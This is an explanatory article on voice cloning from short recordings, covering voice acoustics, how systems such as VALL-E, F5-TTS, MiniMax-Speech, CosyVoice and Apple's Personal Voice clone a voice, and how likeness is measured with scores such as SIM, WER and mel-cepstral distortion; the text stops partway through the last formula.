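# Voice cloning from short recordings: likeness, emotional expression and consent

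## What is a voice clone and what does it copy?

A voice clone is a synthetic voice that sounds like a particular person and can speak any text. Software makes it from a sample of that person's speech, called a reference recording, which can be as short as a few seconds for current systems. Cloning is a branch of text-to-speech synthesis, the conversion of written text into spoken audio. The survey *Voice Cloning* (Azzuni and El Saddik, 2025) found that some researchers use the term only for cases where little audio of the speaker exists, while others apply it to any technology that imitates a speaker. The survey defines cloning as the replication of a specific person's voice with a text-to-speech system, and sets no limit on the length of the recording.

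People who have lost or are losing their speech use clones to speak typed text in a voice that resembles their own. Studios use them for dubbing and narration, and technology companies build them into personal assistants. Criminals use them for impersonation. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (Sun, Yang and Lyu, 2026) describes a 2019 case in which fraudsters imitated the chief executive of a British energy company's parent firm and obtained a transfer of $243,000.

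### What makes a voice recognisable

Speech begins as a buzz, made when air from the lungs vibrates the vocal folds, two folds of tissue in the larynx. Listeners hear the rate of vibration, called the fundamental frequency, as pitch. This rate averages 235 vibrations a second in women and 134 in men while they hold a vowel, according to *Validation and enhancement of a vocal fold medial surface 3D reconstruction approach*.

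The buzz then passes through the vocal tract, the air space of the throat, mouth and nose, which strengthens some frequencies and weakens others. Gunnar Fant developed this account, called the source-filter theory, in the 1960s. *Hearing the physical condition* compares the voice to a violin, where the string sets the note and the hollow body adds its resonances. The strengthened frequencies are called formants. A speaker shifts them by moving the tongue and lips, which makes "had" sound different from "heed", but the size and shape of the tract differ from person to person and affect every sound.

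That mark is a large part of timbre, the quality that distinguishes one voice from another at the same pitch and loudness. Some researchers define timbre more broadly. Listeners in a test for *FC-TTS* (2026), a system with separate controls for timbre and speaking style, read a definition that included pitch range as well as huskiness and nasality.

A voice depends on habit as well as anatomy. Prosody is the pitch, timing, loudness and pauses of a person's speech, and much of it is habit. Accent is also habit. Zhong, Ross and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Utterance-Level Speaker Similarity*, define it as the pattern of pronunciation of a person or a community, including vowels, consonants, intonation and rhythm, so it overlaps with prosody. Zarate, Tian and colleagues (2015), in *Multiple levels of linguistic and paralinguistic features contribute to voice recognition*, trained English speakers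 to recognise five people from non-speech sounds, Mandarin, German, invented English-like words and real English. Recognition improved as the sounds of the language became more familiar, which suggests that listeners rely on pronunciation as well as pitch and timbre.

One person's voice also varies a great deal with mood, health, audience and background noise. *Flexible voices* (Lavan, Burton and colleagues, 2018) describes a test in which people sorted 30 clips by speaker, each about three seconds long, from a television show they had never watched. The clips came from two speakers, but the listeners thought they heard between four and nine. A short reference recording therefore captures only one of a person's many ways of speaking, and a cloning system has to infer the rest from what it has learned about other people.

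### How a computer turns text into a voice

A spectrogram shows most of what a listener hears in a voice. It is a picture of sound, with time running from left to right, frequency from bottom to top, and colour or brightness showing the energy at each point. To make one, software cuts the recording into short overlapping slices, calculates how much of each frequency every slice contains, and lays the results side by side. *Norm-Based Coding of Voice Identity in Human Auditory Cortex* (Latinus, McAleer and colleagues, 2013) includes the spectrogram of a woman saying "had". Narrow stripes mark the harmonics, which are whole multiples of the fundamental frequency, and broader bands mark the formants. The spacing of the stripes shows the pitch, and their spread along the time axis shows the rhythm.

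The classic text-to-speech system works towards such a picture in three stages, which Azzuni and El Saddik set out:

- Text processing turns writing into something pronounceable. It expands numbers and abbreviations (the two uses of "Dr." in "Dr. Lee of Elm Dr." need different words) and converts spelling into phonemes, the distinct sounds of a language.
- The acoustic model turns the phonemes into acoustic features, typically a spectrogram. It has to settle how long each sound lasts and where the pitch rises, and since people can say any sentence in many ways, the text alone does not fix the answer.
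- The vocoder turns the spectrogram into a waveform that a loudspeaker can play. An ordinary spectrogram leaves out phase, the way the waves at different frequencies line up in time, so the vocoder has to supply a plausible version of it.

Many newer systems merge these stages or replace the spectrogram with another way of encoding sound, but the distinction between stages still helps in tracing faults. A mispronounced name usually comes from the text processing, and a flat delivery usually comes from the acoustic model.

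To speak as a particular person, a system of this kind needs a description of that person's voice. A common one is the speaker embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a recording to summarise the speaker's voice. Engineers train the network to tell speakers apart, so two recordings of the same person should yield similar lists. The acoustic model takes the embedding as input along with the phonemes.

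Carbonneau, van Niekerk and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing and Improving Speaker Similarity Assessment for Speech Synthesis*, found that widely used speaker embeddings mainly capture timbre and pitch range and neglect rhythm. This is unsurprising, since the networks are trained to tell speakers apart and can separate most of them without information about how they pause. Sun and colleagues also point out that models trained to minimise their average error drift towards the average voice, so the result sounds human but misses some of what was peculiar to the speaker.

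### Neighbouring technologies

Voice conversion software changes a recording of one person's speech so that it seems to come from another person, the target speaker. The words, and to a large extent the delivery, still come from the original speaker. Sun and colleagues note that conversion systems typically carry over the target speaker's timbre and average prosody but do not reliably capture the accent. A text-to-speech clone starts from text instead of a spoken performance, so the model has to generate the delivery.

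Ready-made synthetic voices also speak any text, but many people share each one. *Making my voice and owning its future* (Preece, Sullivan and colleagues, 2024) draws partly on the experience of Jamie Preece, who has cerebral palsy and speaks through a device with a stock British voice called "Graham". Many of Preece's friends use Graham too, and Preece imagines a meeting in which someone else gets the credit for an idea because both have the same voice. Companies usually build such voices from recordings of an actor reading a script in a neutral style, but they want a serviceable voice, not one that listeners recognise as the actor's. A model can also generate a voice that matches no one. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) tested voices of this kind alongside clones in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*.

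### From hours of recordings to seconds

The film critic Roger Ebert lost the ability to speak in 2006, after surgery for cancer. In 2010 the Edinburgh company CereProc built a computer voice from recordings of him. Its chief voice engineer, Chris Pidcock, told Whitney (2010, *How Roger Ebert found his new voice*) that CereProc normally recorded a speaker in the studio for at least 15 hours. It had about four hours of recordings for Ebert. Decades of his television reviews were little use, because other people interrupted and film soundtracks played in the background. The usable material came from commentary tracks he had recorded for DVDs of films such as *Citizen Kane* and *Casablanca*.

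CereProc used unit selection. Its software cut the transcribed recordings into tiny pieces, with between 50 and several hundred examples of each speech sound, and joined pieces into new sentences. Szklanny and Lachowicz (2022), in *Implementing a Statistical Parametric Speech Synthesis System*, explain that such a system gives each candidate piece a target cost, which is low when the piece suits the sentence, and a joining cost, which is low when it connects smoothly to its neighbour. The software searches for the sequence with the lowest total cost.

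This is why the method needs so much audio. With few examples of a sound, every available piece may fit badly. The synthetic voices of the period were also dull because pieces join more easily when the speaker varies less, as CereProc's chief technical officer, Matthew Aylett, told Scientific American's *Getting Voice*. CereProc couldn't use long stretches of Ebert's commentary because he sounded too enthusiastic, and Aylett remarked that a "more boring and stupid" speaker would have made the job easier. The DVD tracks had also been recorded in different rooms with different microphones, so in the first version a listener could hear the sound change in the middle of a sentence.

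Pidcock expected better results from a statistical model of speech, built from many speakers and then adapted to one. Such a model might need only half an hour of audio, though in 2010 the results were noisy and buzzy. Progress for patients was slow. In 2014 Szklanny and Lachowicz recorded a Polish patient who was about to lose their larynx to cancer. The patient read 2,150 sentences at home in two two-hour sessions, finishing a few hours before being transferred to hospital.

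Cloning a voice now takes only seconds of recorded speech because the models are first trained on other people's voices. BASE TTS, one of the systems that Sun and colleagues review, was trained on more than 100,000 hours of speech. That training covers how many different people sound in English, so the reference recording only has to indicate which kind of voice to produce. In *Acoustic and Perceptual Differences Between Standard and Accented Speech*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave three commercial cloning services about 20 seconds of speech from each speaker.

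Engineers can clone a voice from a recording in two ways. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on one speaker's recordings, which changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. In zero-shot cloning, the user supplies a reference recording along with the text, and the model speaks in the new voice with its parameters unchanged. The length of the recording does not show which method is in use, since Azzuni and El Saddik count fine-tuning on anything from a few seconds to five minutes as "few-shot" cloning.

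Fine-tuning used to produce clearly better clones than zero-shot cloning, which works from a single clip. *Collecting, Curating, and Annotating Good Quality Speech deepfake dataset for Famous Figures* (2025) describes imitating well-known people by both methods. Two models, XTTSv2 and StyleTTS2, improved markedly after fine-tuning on one to three hours of a speaker, but struggled to match the same voices from a single clip. More recent zero-shot models did far better. Zero-shot cloning needs no training run and almost no material, so anyone with a clip of someone talking can use it.

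Sarah Ezekiel, an artist from London, lost the ability to speak to motor neurone disease in 2000. The BBC's *MND left her without a voice* reports that the assistive technology company Smartbox asked for an hour of audio, but the family found only eight seconds, on an old VHS tape with a television partly covering her voice. Simon Poole of Smartbox isolated the voice with ElevenLabs software. The first result was thin, lacked intonation and had an American lilt. A second tool, trained on thousands of voices, then predicted what was missing. The finished voice had a London accent and the slight lisp that Ezekiel remembered, according to eNCA's *AI helps UK woman rediscover lost voice after 25 years*. An old friend found it realistic, which is good evidence that the voice is recognisable, but much of its intonation must come from other people's speech, and the family has no longer recording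 to compare it with.

### Four qualities that come apart

A voice clone's quality can be judged in at least four ways. Likeness is how much the clone sounds like the person. Naturalness is how human it sounds. Intelligibility is how easily listeners understand the words, and expressiveness is how well the voice conveys emotion, emphasis and attitude.

Ebert's synthetic voice sounded like him but was not very expressive. His wife recognised it, and he was pleased that it said "I" the right way. Popular Science's *Roger Ebert to Debut His Miraculous New Voice Synthesizer Today* (2010) reported that it could not assign the correct intonation to words by itself, so CereProc added controls that let him adjust the inflection by hand. CBS News' *Synthesized speech* lists stress and pitch among the things Ebert could tune after typing. Audiences could understand the physicist Stephen Hawking's synthesiser,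 but it was plainly artificial and had an American accent, unlike Hawking himself.

In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) tested likeness and naturalness separately, using ElevenLabs clones of 220 Americans, and found that the clones did better on likeness. In the first test, 304 listeners heard pairs of clips and said whether the same person was speaking in both. When one clip was real and the other was that person's clone, the typical listener answered "same person" about 80% of the time, compared with about 11% for two different people with similar voices. In the second test, 300 other listeners heard single clips and judged whether each was real. They accepted 39% of the clones as real, compared with 67% of the genuine recordings.

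Those listeners did not know the speakers, however, and strangers are easily convinced by a clone. Zhong and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people distinguished recordings of their own voice from synthetic versions with 87% accuracy. They relied mainly on accent and prosody, which a speaker embedding captures least well.

A clone can gain one quality while losing another. Yang and colleagues cloned 20 speakers of standard Mandarin and 20 with a heavy regional accent, and asked 67 native listeners to rate the results. The clones were easier to understand than the original recordings, especially for the accented speakers. But the accented speakers' clones resembled the original voices less closely than the standard speakers' clones did. Both findings would make sense if cloning shifted the accents towards standard pronunciation. Whether that shift is an improvement depends on what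 the speaker wanted.

Colin Portnuff, an engineer who lost the ability to speak to motor neurone disease, used a generic American voice. Preece and colleagues recount that Portnuff told researchers in 2006 of beginning to identify with it. Portnuff would still have replaced it with a more expressive one, and wanted to be able to sound "sarcastic or sincere".

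## How does a model speak in a new voice after a few seconds of recording?

A zero-shot cloning system has to keep the voice of the reference recording while replacing the words. Designs differ mainly in how they represent the recording for the part of the model that generates speech. Some reduce it to a single short list of numbers, while others feed in a compressed version of the recording and generate a continuation of it. The choice affects how closely the output matches the speaker's voice and how much it reproduces other features of the recording, such as room echo or the speaker's mood that day.

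### One list of numbers

*Transfer Learning from Speaker Verification to Multispeaker Text-To-Speech Synthesis* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that Google built from three separately trained neural networks. A speaker encoder computes a speaker embedding of 256 numbers. The synthesiser, the system's acoustic model, receives this embedding as an extra input at every time step. The vocoder doesn't need the embedding, because the spectrogram already contains what distinguishes the voice.

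Google trained the encoder separately from any speech synthesis, using 36 million short utterances from 18,000 English speakers in the United States, labelled by speaker but not transcribed. Training pushes the embeddings of two clips by the same person towards a high cosine similarity, which means that the two lists of numbers, treated as arrows, point in nearly the same direction. Embeddings of different people end up pointing in different directions. To handle a recording of any length, the software cuts it into overlapping windows of 0.8 seconds, computes an embedding for each and averages them.

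Such an average can hold more than timbre. The synthetic speech sometimes copied the intonation of the reference recording, and to some extent its pace. This is partly because, for each of Google's training examples, the embedding came from the same recording that the synthesiser had to reproduce. Any trace of pace or liveliness in the embedding made the task easier, so training encouraged the synthesiser to use it. Jia and colleagues suggested taking the embedding from a different recording of the same speaker, a remedy that later systems adopted.

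The clones lost other traits. Their pitch and formants were roughly right, but listeners found them less like the speaker when the synthesiser had never trained on that person. The encoder's training data came only from North America, and some speakers in a mostly British test set came out with a different accent. A longer reference recording can't do much about these losses, because the encoder reduces a minute of speech to 256 numbers, just as it does five seconds.

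### Why an unheard voice is no obstacle

Some earlier systems stored an embedding, a list of numbers representing a voice, for each speaker in the training data. They could not produce a new speaker's voice because they had no embedding for it. An encoder can calculate an embedding from a recording of any speaker, but the synthesiser must also work well with embeddings that did not occur in its training.

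A synthesiser trained on only a few speakers can use each embedding as a label and memorise the voice that goes with it. With thousands of speakers, it does better by learning how the sound changes as the numbers in the embedding change. A new voice is then a new combination of properties the synthesiser has already learned, and it probably lies close to several voices in the training data.

Jia and colleagues found that a synthesiser trained on about 1,200 speakers reproduced unheard voices much better than one trained on 98, at least when the voices came from outside the collection of recordings used in training. The larger collection also had about ten times as many hours of speech, so the number of speakers may not explain the whole difference. When they increased the encoder's training data from about 1,200 speakers to 18,000 and kept the synthesiser's data the same, both naturalness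 and likeness improved. The encoders trained on the fewest speakers also produced shorter embeddings, which could account for part of the gain, but likeness still rose from 2,400 to 8,400 to 18,000 speakers with the length fixed at 256.

In a further experiment, the researchers skipped the encoder and fed the synthesiser random lists of numbers. It produced natural-sounding speech in voices that did not closely match anyone in the training data. A synthesiser that had only memorised its training speakers couldn't do that, so it had evidently learned a continuous range of voices, including many that belong to nobody.

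The encoder needs no transcripts and tolerates noisy audio, so it can train on far more people than the synthesiser can. This was a large advantage in 2018, when good-quality transcribed speech was scarce. Speech recognisers have since become good enough to transcribe audio from the internet, and later designs train the whole model on huge numbers of speakers.

### Continuing the recording

In *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) dropped the embedding and used a language model to clone voices. Language models, the kind of network behind chatbots, generate text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens so far. Their system, Microsoft's VALL-E, generates sound in the same way.

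Raw audio suits this method badly because three seconds of speech, at 24,000 samples a second, is a sequence of 72,000 items, each with 65,536 possible values. A neural codec makes the sequence far shorter. Engineers developed these codecs to compress audio for transmission. One network encodes the waveform as a series of codes, and another rebuilds the waveform from them. VALL-E uses a codec called EnCodec, which produces one frame for every 320 samples, or 75 frames a second. Each frame starts as a list of numbers that could take any value, and the codec uses residual quantisation to replace it with a few codes from a fixed set.

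The method uses several codebooks. A codebook is a numbered table of lists, 1,024 of them in this case. The software finds the entry in the first codebook that comes closest to the frame, notes its number, and subtracts the entry from the frame. The remainder is called the residual. The software looks for the closest match to the residual in the second codebook, subtracts again, and continues through eight codebooks. A length of 6.37 metres can be written down in the same way, as 6 metres, plus 4 tenths, minus 3 hundredths. If e is the original frame and q₁ to q₈ are the chosen entries, then

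e ≈ q₁ + q₂ + … + q₈

The first code gives a rough version of the sound, including much of the speaker's identity, and each later code corrects errors left by the earlier ones. The eight codebooks contain only 8,192 entries in total, but choosing one entry from each gives 1,024⁸ possible combinations for a frame, or about a million billion billion.

A codec that produces 75 frames a second, with 8 codes per frame, turns three seconds of speech into 3 × 75 × 8 = 1,800 tokens. Each token takes 10 bits because it can have 1,024 (2¹⁰) values, so a second of speech takes 6,000 bits, compared with 384,000 for the raw audio.

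To clone a voice, VALL-E needs a transcript of the reference recording as well as the recording itself. Suppose that the recording is three seconds long:

1. The software joins the phonemes of the transcript to the phonemes of the new text.
2. It takes the 225 tokens that the first codebook gives for the recording and places them at the start of the output.
3. The language model continues from there, adding one token for each frame, until it produces an end marker.
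4. A second network fills in the other seven codebooks, one codebook at a time but for all frames at once. It uses all 1,800 tokens of the recording as a guide.
5. The codec turns the new tokens into a waveform.

In effect, the model continues a reading that someone else has begun. Microsoft trained VALL-E on 60,000 hours of English audiobooks read by about 7,000 people, and its language model learned to predict each token from the ones before. A passage nearly always has the same reader throughout, so the model predicts best when it keeps the voice the same. Microsoft therefore did not have to train it specifically for cloning. When Wang and colleagues left out the reference tokens in step 3, most of the likeness disappeared, even though the second network still had them.

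Room echo and the speaker's emotion usually stay the same throughout a short recording, as the voice does, so VALL-E produced echoing speech from an echoing reference and angry speech from an angry one. It also tends to keep the speaker's pace, because it sets the length of each sound as it generates speech. Wang and colleagues support the findings on echo and emotion with sample recordings instead of a listening test, so they show that this copying happens but not how often.

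VALL-E's output also varies from one run to the next, so a user who dislikes one reading can generate another. The software picks each first-codebook token at random, with more likely tokens picked more often, because searching for the most probable sequence could get stuck in an endless loop. Two runs on the sentence "I must do something about it" gave one version with a stress on "must" and one without.

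The language model also sometimes skipped, repeated or slurred words, because nothing forced it to work through the text in order. *VALL-E 2* (2024) describes two later systems, ELLA-V and RALL-E, that reduced these errors by predicting which part of the text each stretch of speech belongs to. VALL-E 2 itself made the choice of tokens more stable without that information. *Beyond Fixed Targets* (2026) still describes the same basic method for zero-shot cloning, in which the new text is attached to the reference transcript and the output continues the reference tokens.

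### Filling in a gap

A language model of this kind has to generate speech in order, whereas F5-TTS generates a whole utterance at once and works on spectrograms instead of codec tokens. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2024) trained it on about 95,000 hours of English and Chinese speech with a task called infilling. The training software blanks out 70% to 100% of the frames in a recording's spectrogram, and the model has to restore them from the remaining frames and the full transcript.

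It does so by flow matching, a way of turning random noise into speech through many small steps. Call the real spectrogram x₁, and call a spectrogram of pure noise x₀. During training, the software picks a random time t between 0 and 1 and mixes the two:

xₜ = (1 − t)x₀ + t x₁

At t = 0 the mixture is all noise, and at t = 1 it is all speech. Between them runs a straight path with the direction x₁ − x₀. The network, v, has to predict this direction from the mixture, the time, and the condition c, which stands for the text and the speech that was left intact. The training loss is the average squared error of the prediction:

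L = E ‖v(xₜ, t, c) − (x₁ − x₀)‖²

E stands for the average over many recordings, noise samples and times. If the noise at one point of the spectrogram is 0.2 and the real speech there is 1.0, the mixture halfway along the path is 0.6, and the right answer is 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8.

To generate speech, the software starts with fresh noise, calculates the direction, moves a short distance along it, and repeats the calculation from the new position. Covering the whole distance in one step would produce blurred speech. At the start the mixture contains no speech, and people could say the sentence in many ways, so the best available prediction points towards the average of all of them. The blurring would be a more extreme case of the drift towards the average voice that Sun and colleagues describe. After a small step, some ways of saying the sentence fit the mixture better than others, and the predictions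 become more specific. More steps give a more accurate result but take longer. Chen and colleagues reason that the early steps settle the outline of the speech, including which sound comes where, and that the later ones add detail. F5-TTS therefore takes more of its steps near the beginning.

Even with the text and the reference as inputs, the model may follow them too loosely. A technique called classifier-free guidance strengthens their influence. In training, the software sometimes withholds the reference speech, and sometimes both the speech and the text, so the network also learns to predict a direction without them. In generation it makes both predictions and exaggerates the difference:

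v_guided = v(xₜ, t, c) + α[v(xₜ, t, c) − v(xₜ, t)]

If the prediction is 0.8 with the condition and 0.5 without it, a guidance strength α of 2 gives 0.8 + 2 × 0.3 = 1.4. This moves the result away from speech in general and towards the given text in the given voice. Stronger guidance makes the output more faithful but less varied. Guidance also doubles the computing time, because the network runs twice at every step. *Towards Flow-Matching-based TTS without Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) moves the correction into training by changing the direction the network must predict, so one run per step is enough.

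F5-TTS clones a voice by infilling a very large gap in a spectrogram. The software places the reference spectrogram at the front, leaves the rest empty, and joins the reference transcript to the new text. The model then fills the empty part, and the software cuts off the reference and passes the new part to a vocoder.

F5-TTS sets the length of the gap using the speaker's average pace in the reference recording. If the recording has 45 characters of text and lasts three seconds, a new sentence of 90 characters gets six seconds. A long hesitation in the recording therefore makes the new sentence slower. Noise and mood probably carry over as well, for the same reason as in VALL-E: in training, the missing part of a recording usually has the same background and mood as the part next to it.

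### A speaker encoder trained with the rest of the model

VALL-E and F5-TTS both need a transcript of the reference recording. An unclear recording is hard to transcribe, and relying on a transcript can cause errors when the recording and the new text are in different languages. *MiniMax-Speech* (2025), a report by the Chinese company MiniMax, returns to the speaker encoder, which needs only the audio.

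Like Google's encoder, MiniMax's reduces a recording of any length to a fixed-size list of numbers. But Google trained its encoder to tell speakers apart and then froze it, while MiniMax trains the encoder together with the language model that produces the speech. The list can therefore include any information about the speaker that improves the generated speech, even if it doesn't help to tell people apart. The encoder also trains on all 32 languages that the system supports. During training, it hears a different recording of the same speaker from the one the model has to produce, as Jia and colleagues had recommended. The melody of one sentence does little to help predict another, so the encoder is less likely to include it in the list.

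MiniMax found that its encoder, trained jointly with the synthesiser, gave better likeness and clearer speech than one trained separately to recognise speakers. In Google's 2018 tests, however, a separately trained encoder beat the jointly trained ones. The two results are compatible because Google's joint training could use only the 1,200 or so speakers with transcripts, while its separate encoder learned from 18,000. Transcribed speech is now plentiful, so joint training is no longer limited to fewer speakers.

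The system can also use a transcribed example, much as VALL-E does, in addition to the list from the encoder. (MiniMax calls this "one-shot" cloning and reserves "zero-shot" for the encoder alone, but both are zero-shot in the usual sense because the model's parameters stay the same.) The example brings the clone closer to the reference recording, but it also ties the delivery of the new sentence to that of the recording. A cheerful recording, for instance, can make it harder to deliver bad news in a fitting tone. With the encoder alone, the model produced intonation that suited the new text, made fewer pronunciation errors, and sounded more natural to listeners. These results come from MiniMax's tests of its own product, but the trade-off follows from the design.

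MiniMax describes the encoder's output as containing "prosodic style" as well as timbre, so a habitual drawl may carry over while the melody of a particular sentence does not. For customers who supply more recordings, MiniMax offers a closer match by adjusting only the list of numbers that describes the voice.

### Current systems combine the designs

Each of these methods has a drawback that another avoids. Codec tokens lose some acoustic detail, and small errors can build up over a long sequence. Flow matching over a whole utterance sounds good, but the listener has to wait for all the steps to finish, which is awkward in conversation. Many recent systems therefore use a language model to generate a short sequence of tokens that outlines the speech, then a flow-matching model to turn those tokens into detailed sound. Du, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *CosyVoice 3*, call this arrangement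 a mainstream choice in industry. MiniMax-Speech uses it too.

Alibaba's CosyVoice 2 is one such hybrid. Its tokens come from a network trained for speech recognition, so they reliably contain the words but may not contain the timbre. According to *Optimality of FSQ Tokens for Continuous Diffusion for Categorical Data* (2026), the flow-matching model adds the timbre from a speaker embedding, while the language model receives the reference transcript and tokens, as in VALL-E, and picks up the style of speaking from them. Because style and timbre enter at different points, engineers have a way to change one without the other.

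For CosyVoice 3, Du and colleagues trained the network that produces the tokens on additional tasks, including emotion recognition and speaker analysis, so the tokens would capture more of the speaker's delivery. They also expanded the training data for speech generation from ten thousand hours to a million.

Alibaba's Qwen team trained on even more speech, over five million hours. *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with a jointly trained speaker encoder. As with MiniMax, a user can clone a voice from the embedding alone or supply a recording with its transcript, which preserves the prosody better. Choosing the tokens is difficult, according to the report, because tokens that mainly represent the words leave too little room for expression, while tokens that represent every acoustic detail make the sequence hard to predict, and errors accumulate. The team released two versions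 with different compromises. One uses a single token per frame and needs flow matching to restore the detail. The other uses 16 tokens per frame. The first mainly represents the words, and the other 15 add acoustic detail through residual quantisation. Together they hold enough information for a small decoder to produce the waveform directly, so speech can start about a tenth of a second after the text arrives.

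The newest member of the family is Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS, which Xiang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS*, present as a successor to CosyVoice 3. It cuts the number of tokens in half again. Three seconds of speech now take very few tokens compared with VALL-E:

| System | Frames per second | Tokens per frame | Tokens for 3 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| VALL-E (2023) | 75 | 8 | 1,800 |
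| Qwen3-TTS, 16-token version (2026) | 12.5 | 16 | 600 |
| CosyVoice 3 (2025) | 25 | 1 | 75 |
| Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS (2026) | 12.5 | 1 | about 38 |

Each token in Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS encodes ten numbers, each rounded to one of three levels, so there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible tokens. That is just under 16 bits per token, or about 200 bits per second of speech, compared with 6,000 in VALL-E. Two hundred bits per second is too little to describe a voice in any detail, so the flow-matching model gets the voice from the spectrogram of the reference recording and a speaker embedding. It also receives the language model's internal values, which contain more information than the language model's final tokens.

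Xiang and colleagues also trained the system not to copy noise. In one stage of training, they kept the language model fixed and gave the flow-matching model deliberately degraded reference recordings, with clean speech from the same speaker as the target. The damage included echo, background noise, Bluetooth and telephone sound, gaps from lost data, and a hand or mask over the microphone. VALL-E, by contrast, preserved the room's acoustics because its training rewarded consistency. Whether a clone inherits a bad recording's faults thus depends on training as much as on the basic design.

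A later stage used reinforcement learning, in which the software generates several versions of a sentence, scores them, and adjusts the model towards those with better scores. The score for the flow-matching model combines how well a speech recogniser recognises the words, an automatic estimate of sound quality, and the cosine similarity between the speaker embeddings of the clone and the reference. Carbonneau and colleagues found that widely used embeddings largely neglect rhythm, so the similarity part of the score probably does little to improve the clone's rhythm. Separate reinforcement learning for the language model rewarded plausible pauses, but these may not fall where the speaker would have paused.

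Some systems now generate speech as continuous values instead of discrete tokens, so they lose nothing to rounding. Xiang and colleagues mention DiTAR, Dots.TTS and VoxCPM2, which produce these values in short stretches, one after another, as a language model produces text. But an error in one stretch can spread to the next, and long passages are harder to keep consistent.

### Training the model on one person

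When it came out in 2023, Apple's Personal Voice, a feature for people at risk of losing their speech, fine-tuned a model on the user's device instead of using zero-shot cloning.

Apple's researchers describe a system with the classic three stages. Apple first trains an acoustic model and a vocoder on 300 hours of speech from 1,000 people. The user then reads 150 sentences aloud, and the device trains both models further on these recordings overnight, while it is locked and charging. The recordings don't have to leave the device, which needs an internet connection only to download the pretrained model.

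Apple retrains only two parts of the acoustic model, the one that generates the spectrogram and the one that predicts the length, pitch and loudness of each phoneme. The part that processes the phonemes stays the same. The model can therefore adopt the speaker's typical timing and intonation as well as the timbre, though it learns them from someone reading prepared sentences, and people seldom talk to their families that way. The researchers had hoped to save training time by using one vocoder for everybody, but it produced more glitches, noise and odd prosody with voices it hadn't trained on, so Personal Voice retrains the whole vocoder too.

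A model fine-tuned on a flawed recording can reproduce the flaws. To prevent this, before training starts, Apple's software discards very noisy recordings, removes background sounds from the rest, cleans up their spectrograms with another neural network, and converts the result back to audio. In Apple's listening tests, this improved the quality of the finished voice.

Fine-tuning on a single short recording is riskier, because a large model can easily fit a few sentences too closely and get worse at everything else. One remedy is to train fewer parameters. Bondaruk and Kubiak (2025), in *LoRP-TTS*, used low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original parameters alone and learns a small correction to them. For a 1,000 by 1,000 table of parameters, the correction might be the product of a 1,000 by 8 table and an 8 by 1,000 table, so training sets 16,000 numbers instead of a million. They applied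 it to single recordings of spontaneous speech in noisy places, which zero-shot models often imitate badly. The clones became much more like the speakers and stayed just as natural.

Xiang and colleagues instead mix the speaker's recordings with an equal duration of general speech, so that the model keeps its command of other sentences and styles. They then freeze the language model and train only the flow-matching part on the speaker's recordings alone. *Beyond Fixed Targets* deals with the hardest case, in which only one recording exists. The model can practise on any amount of text, but there is no recording of the speaker reading it. The paper proposes on-policy training, in which a model learns from speech it has generated itself.

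Apple (2025) announced a version of Personal Voice that creates a "smoother, more natural-sounding voice" from 10 phrases in less than a minute. According to 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 made one of iPhone’s wildest, most unique features a lot better*, users previously had to read 150 sentences, which took about 15 minutes, and the new version works only on iPhones that support Apple Intelligence, the company's set of AI features. Older phones still seem to use the old procedure. Karok (2025), in *interesting observation with personal voice if non-ai enabled phone is used*, a post on a forum for blind and partially sighted Apple users, reported that an iPhone 14 Pro Max still required 150 phrases and produced a worse voice.

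Apple does not appear to have published how the new version works. Its announcement mentions only advances in "on-device machine learning and artificial intelligence", and its researchers' account covers the 2023 version, whose overnight training cannot fit into a minute. Apple may have switched to zero-shot cloning, or it may still fine-tune the model but adjust far fewer parameters. Zero-shot cloning on a phone is already feasible. *LeanTTS* (2026) presents a system for Mandarin and English that clones voices it was not trained on. It has 18.9 million parameters, about one eightieth as many as CosyVoice 3, and is small enough to run on the user's own device.

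## How closely do clones match the person, and how is likeness measured?

People who know a voice are harder to convince with a clone than strangers are, but most published claims about likeness aren't based on tests with either group. Listening tests are slow and expensive, so developers rely on scores that software can compute.

### The usual measures

The commonest score for likeness is speaker similarity, or SIM. Software computes a speaker embedding for the reference recording and another for the clone's speech, then takes the cosine of the angle between them. With the embeddings written as a and b,

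SIM = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the products. The bottom divides out the lengths of the two arrows, so only their directions matter. Real embeddings often contain hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. If the reference recording gives (3, 4) and the clone gives (4, 3), the products add up to 12 + 12 = 24, each arrow has a length of 5, and SIM is 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96. A different speaker at (4, −3) would score 0, because the products cancel out (12 − 12 = 0). SIM ranges from −1 to 1, though some reports multiply it by 100.

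*Selective Classifier-free Guidance for Zero-shot Text-to-speech* (2025) pairs SIM, as a check on faithfulness to the recording, with word error rate (WER), as a check on faithfulness to the text. A speech recogniser transcribes the clone's speech. Software then counts the words that the transcript gets wrong (S), leaves out (D) or adds (I), and divides by the number of words in the intended text (N):

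WER = (S + D + I) / N

Suppose the text is "She sold the old red boat on Friday" and the transcript reads "She sold the old bread boat Friday". Of the eight words in the text, one is wrong and one is missing, so the WER is 25%. For Chinese, researchers count characters instead, which gives the character error rate, or CER.

The speech recogniser itself causes some of these errors. *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report* (2026) gives error rates for real recordings ranging from about 4% in one language to 29% in another, so a clone's error rate should be compared with that of real speech in the same language. Even a perfect score is not evidence of likeness, because any clear voice can get one.

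Mel-cepstral distortion is an older measure that compares the sound itself. It needs a real recording of the person speaking the same sentence as the clone. Software describes each short slice of both recordings by a couple of dozen numbers, called mel-cepstral coefficients, which capture the broad shape of the spectrum on a frequency scale adapted to human hearing. It stretches one recording in time until the matching sounds line up, and then compares the slices pair by pair. If c_d and ĉ_d are the coefficients numbered d in the real slice and the cloned one, the distortion in decibels is

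MCD = (10 / ln 10) √(2 Σ (c_d − ĉ_d)²)

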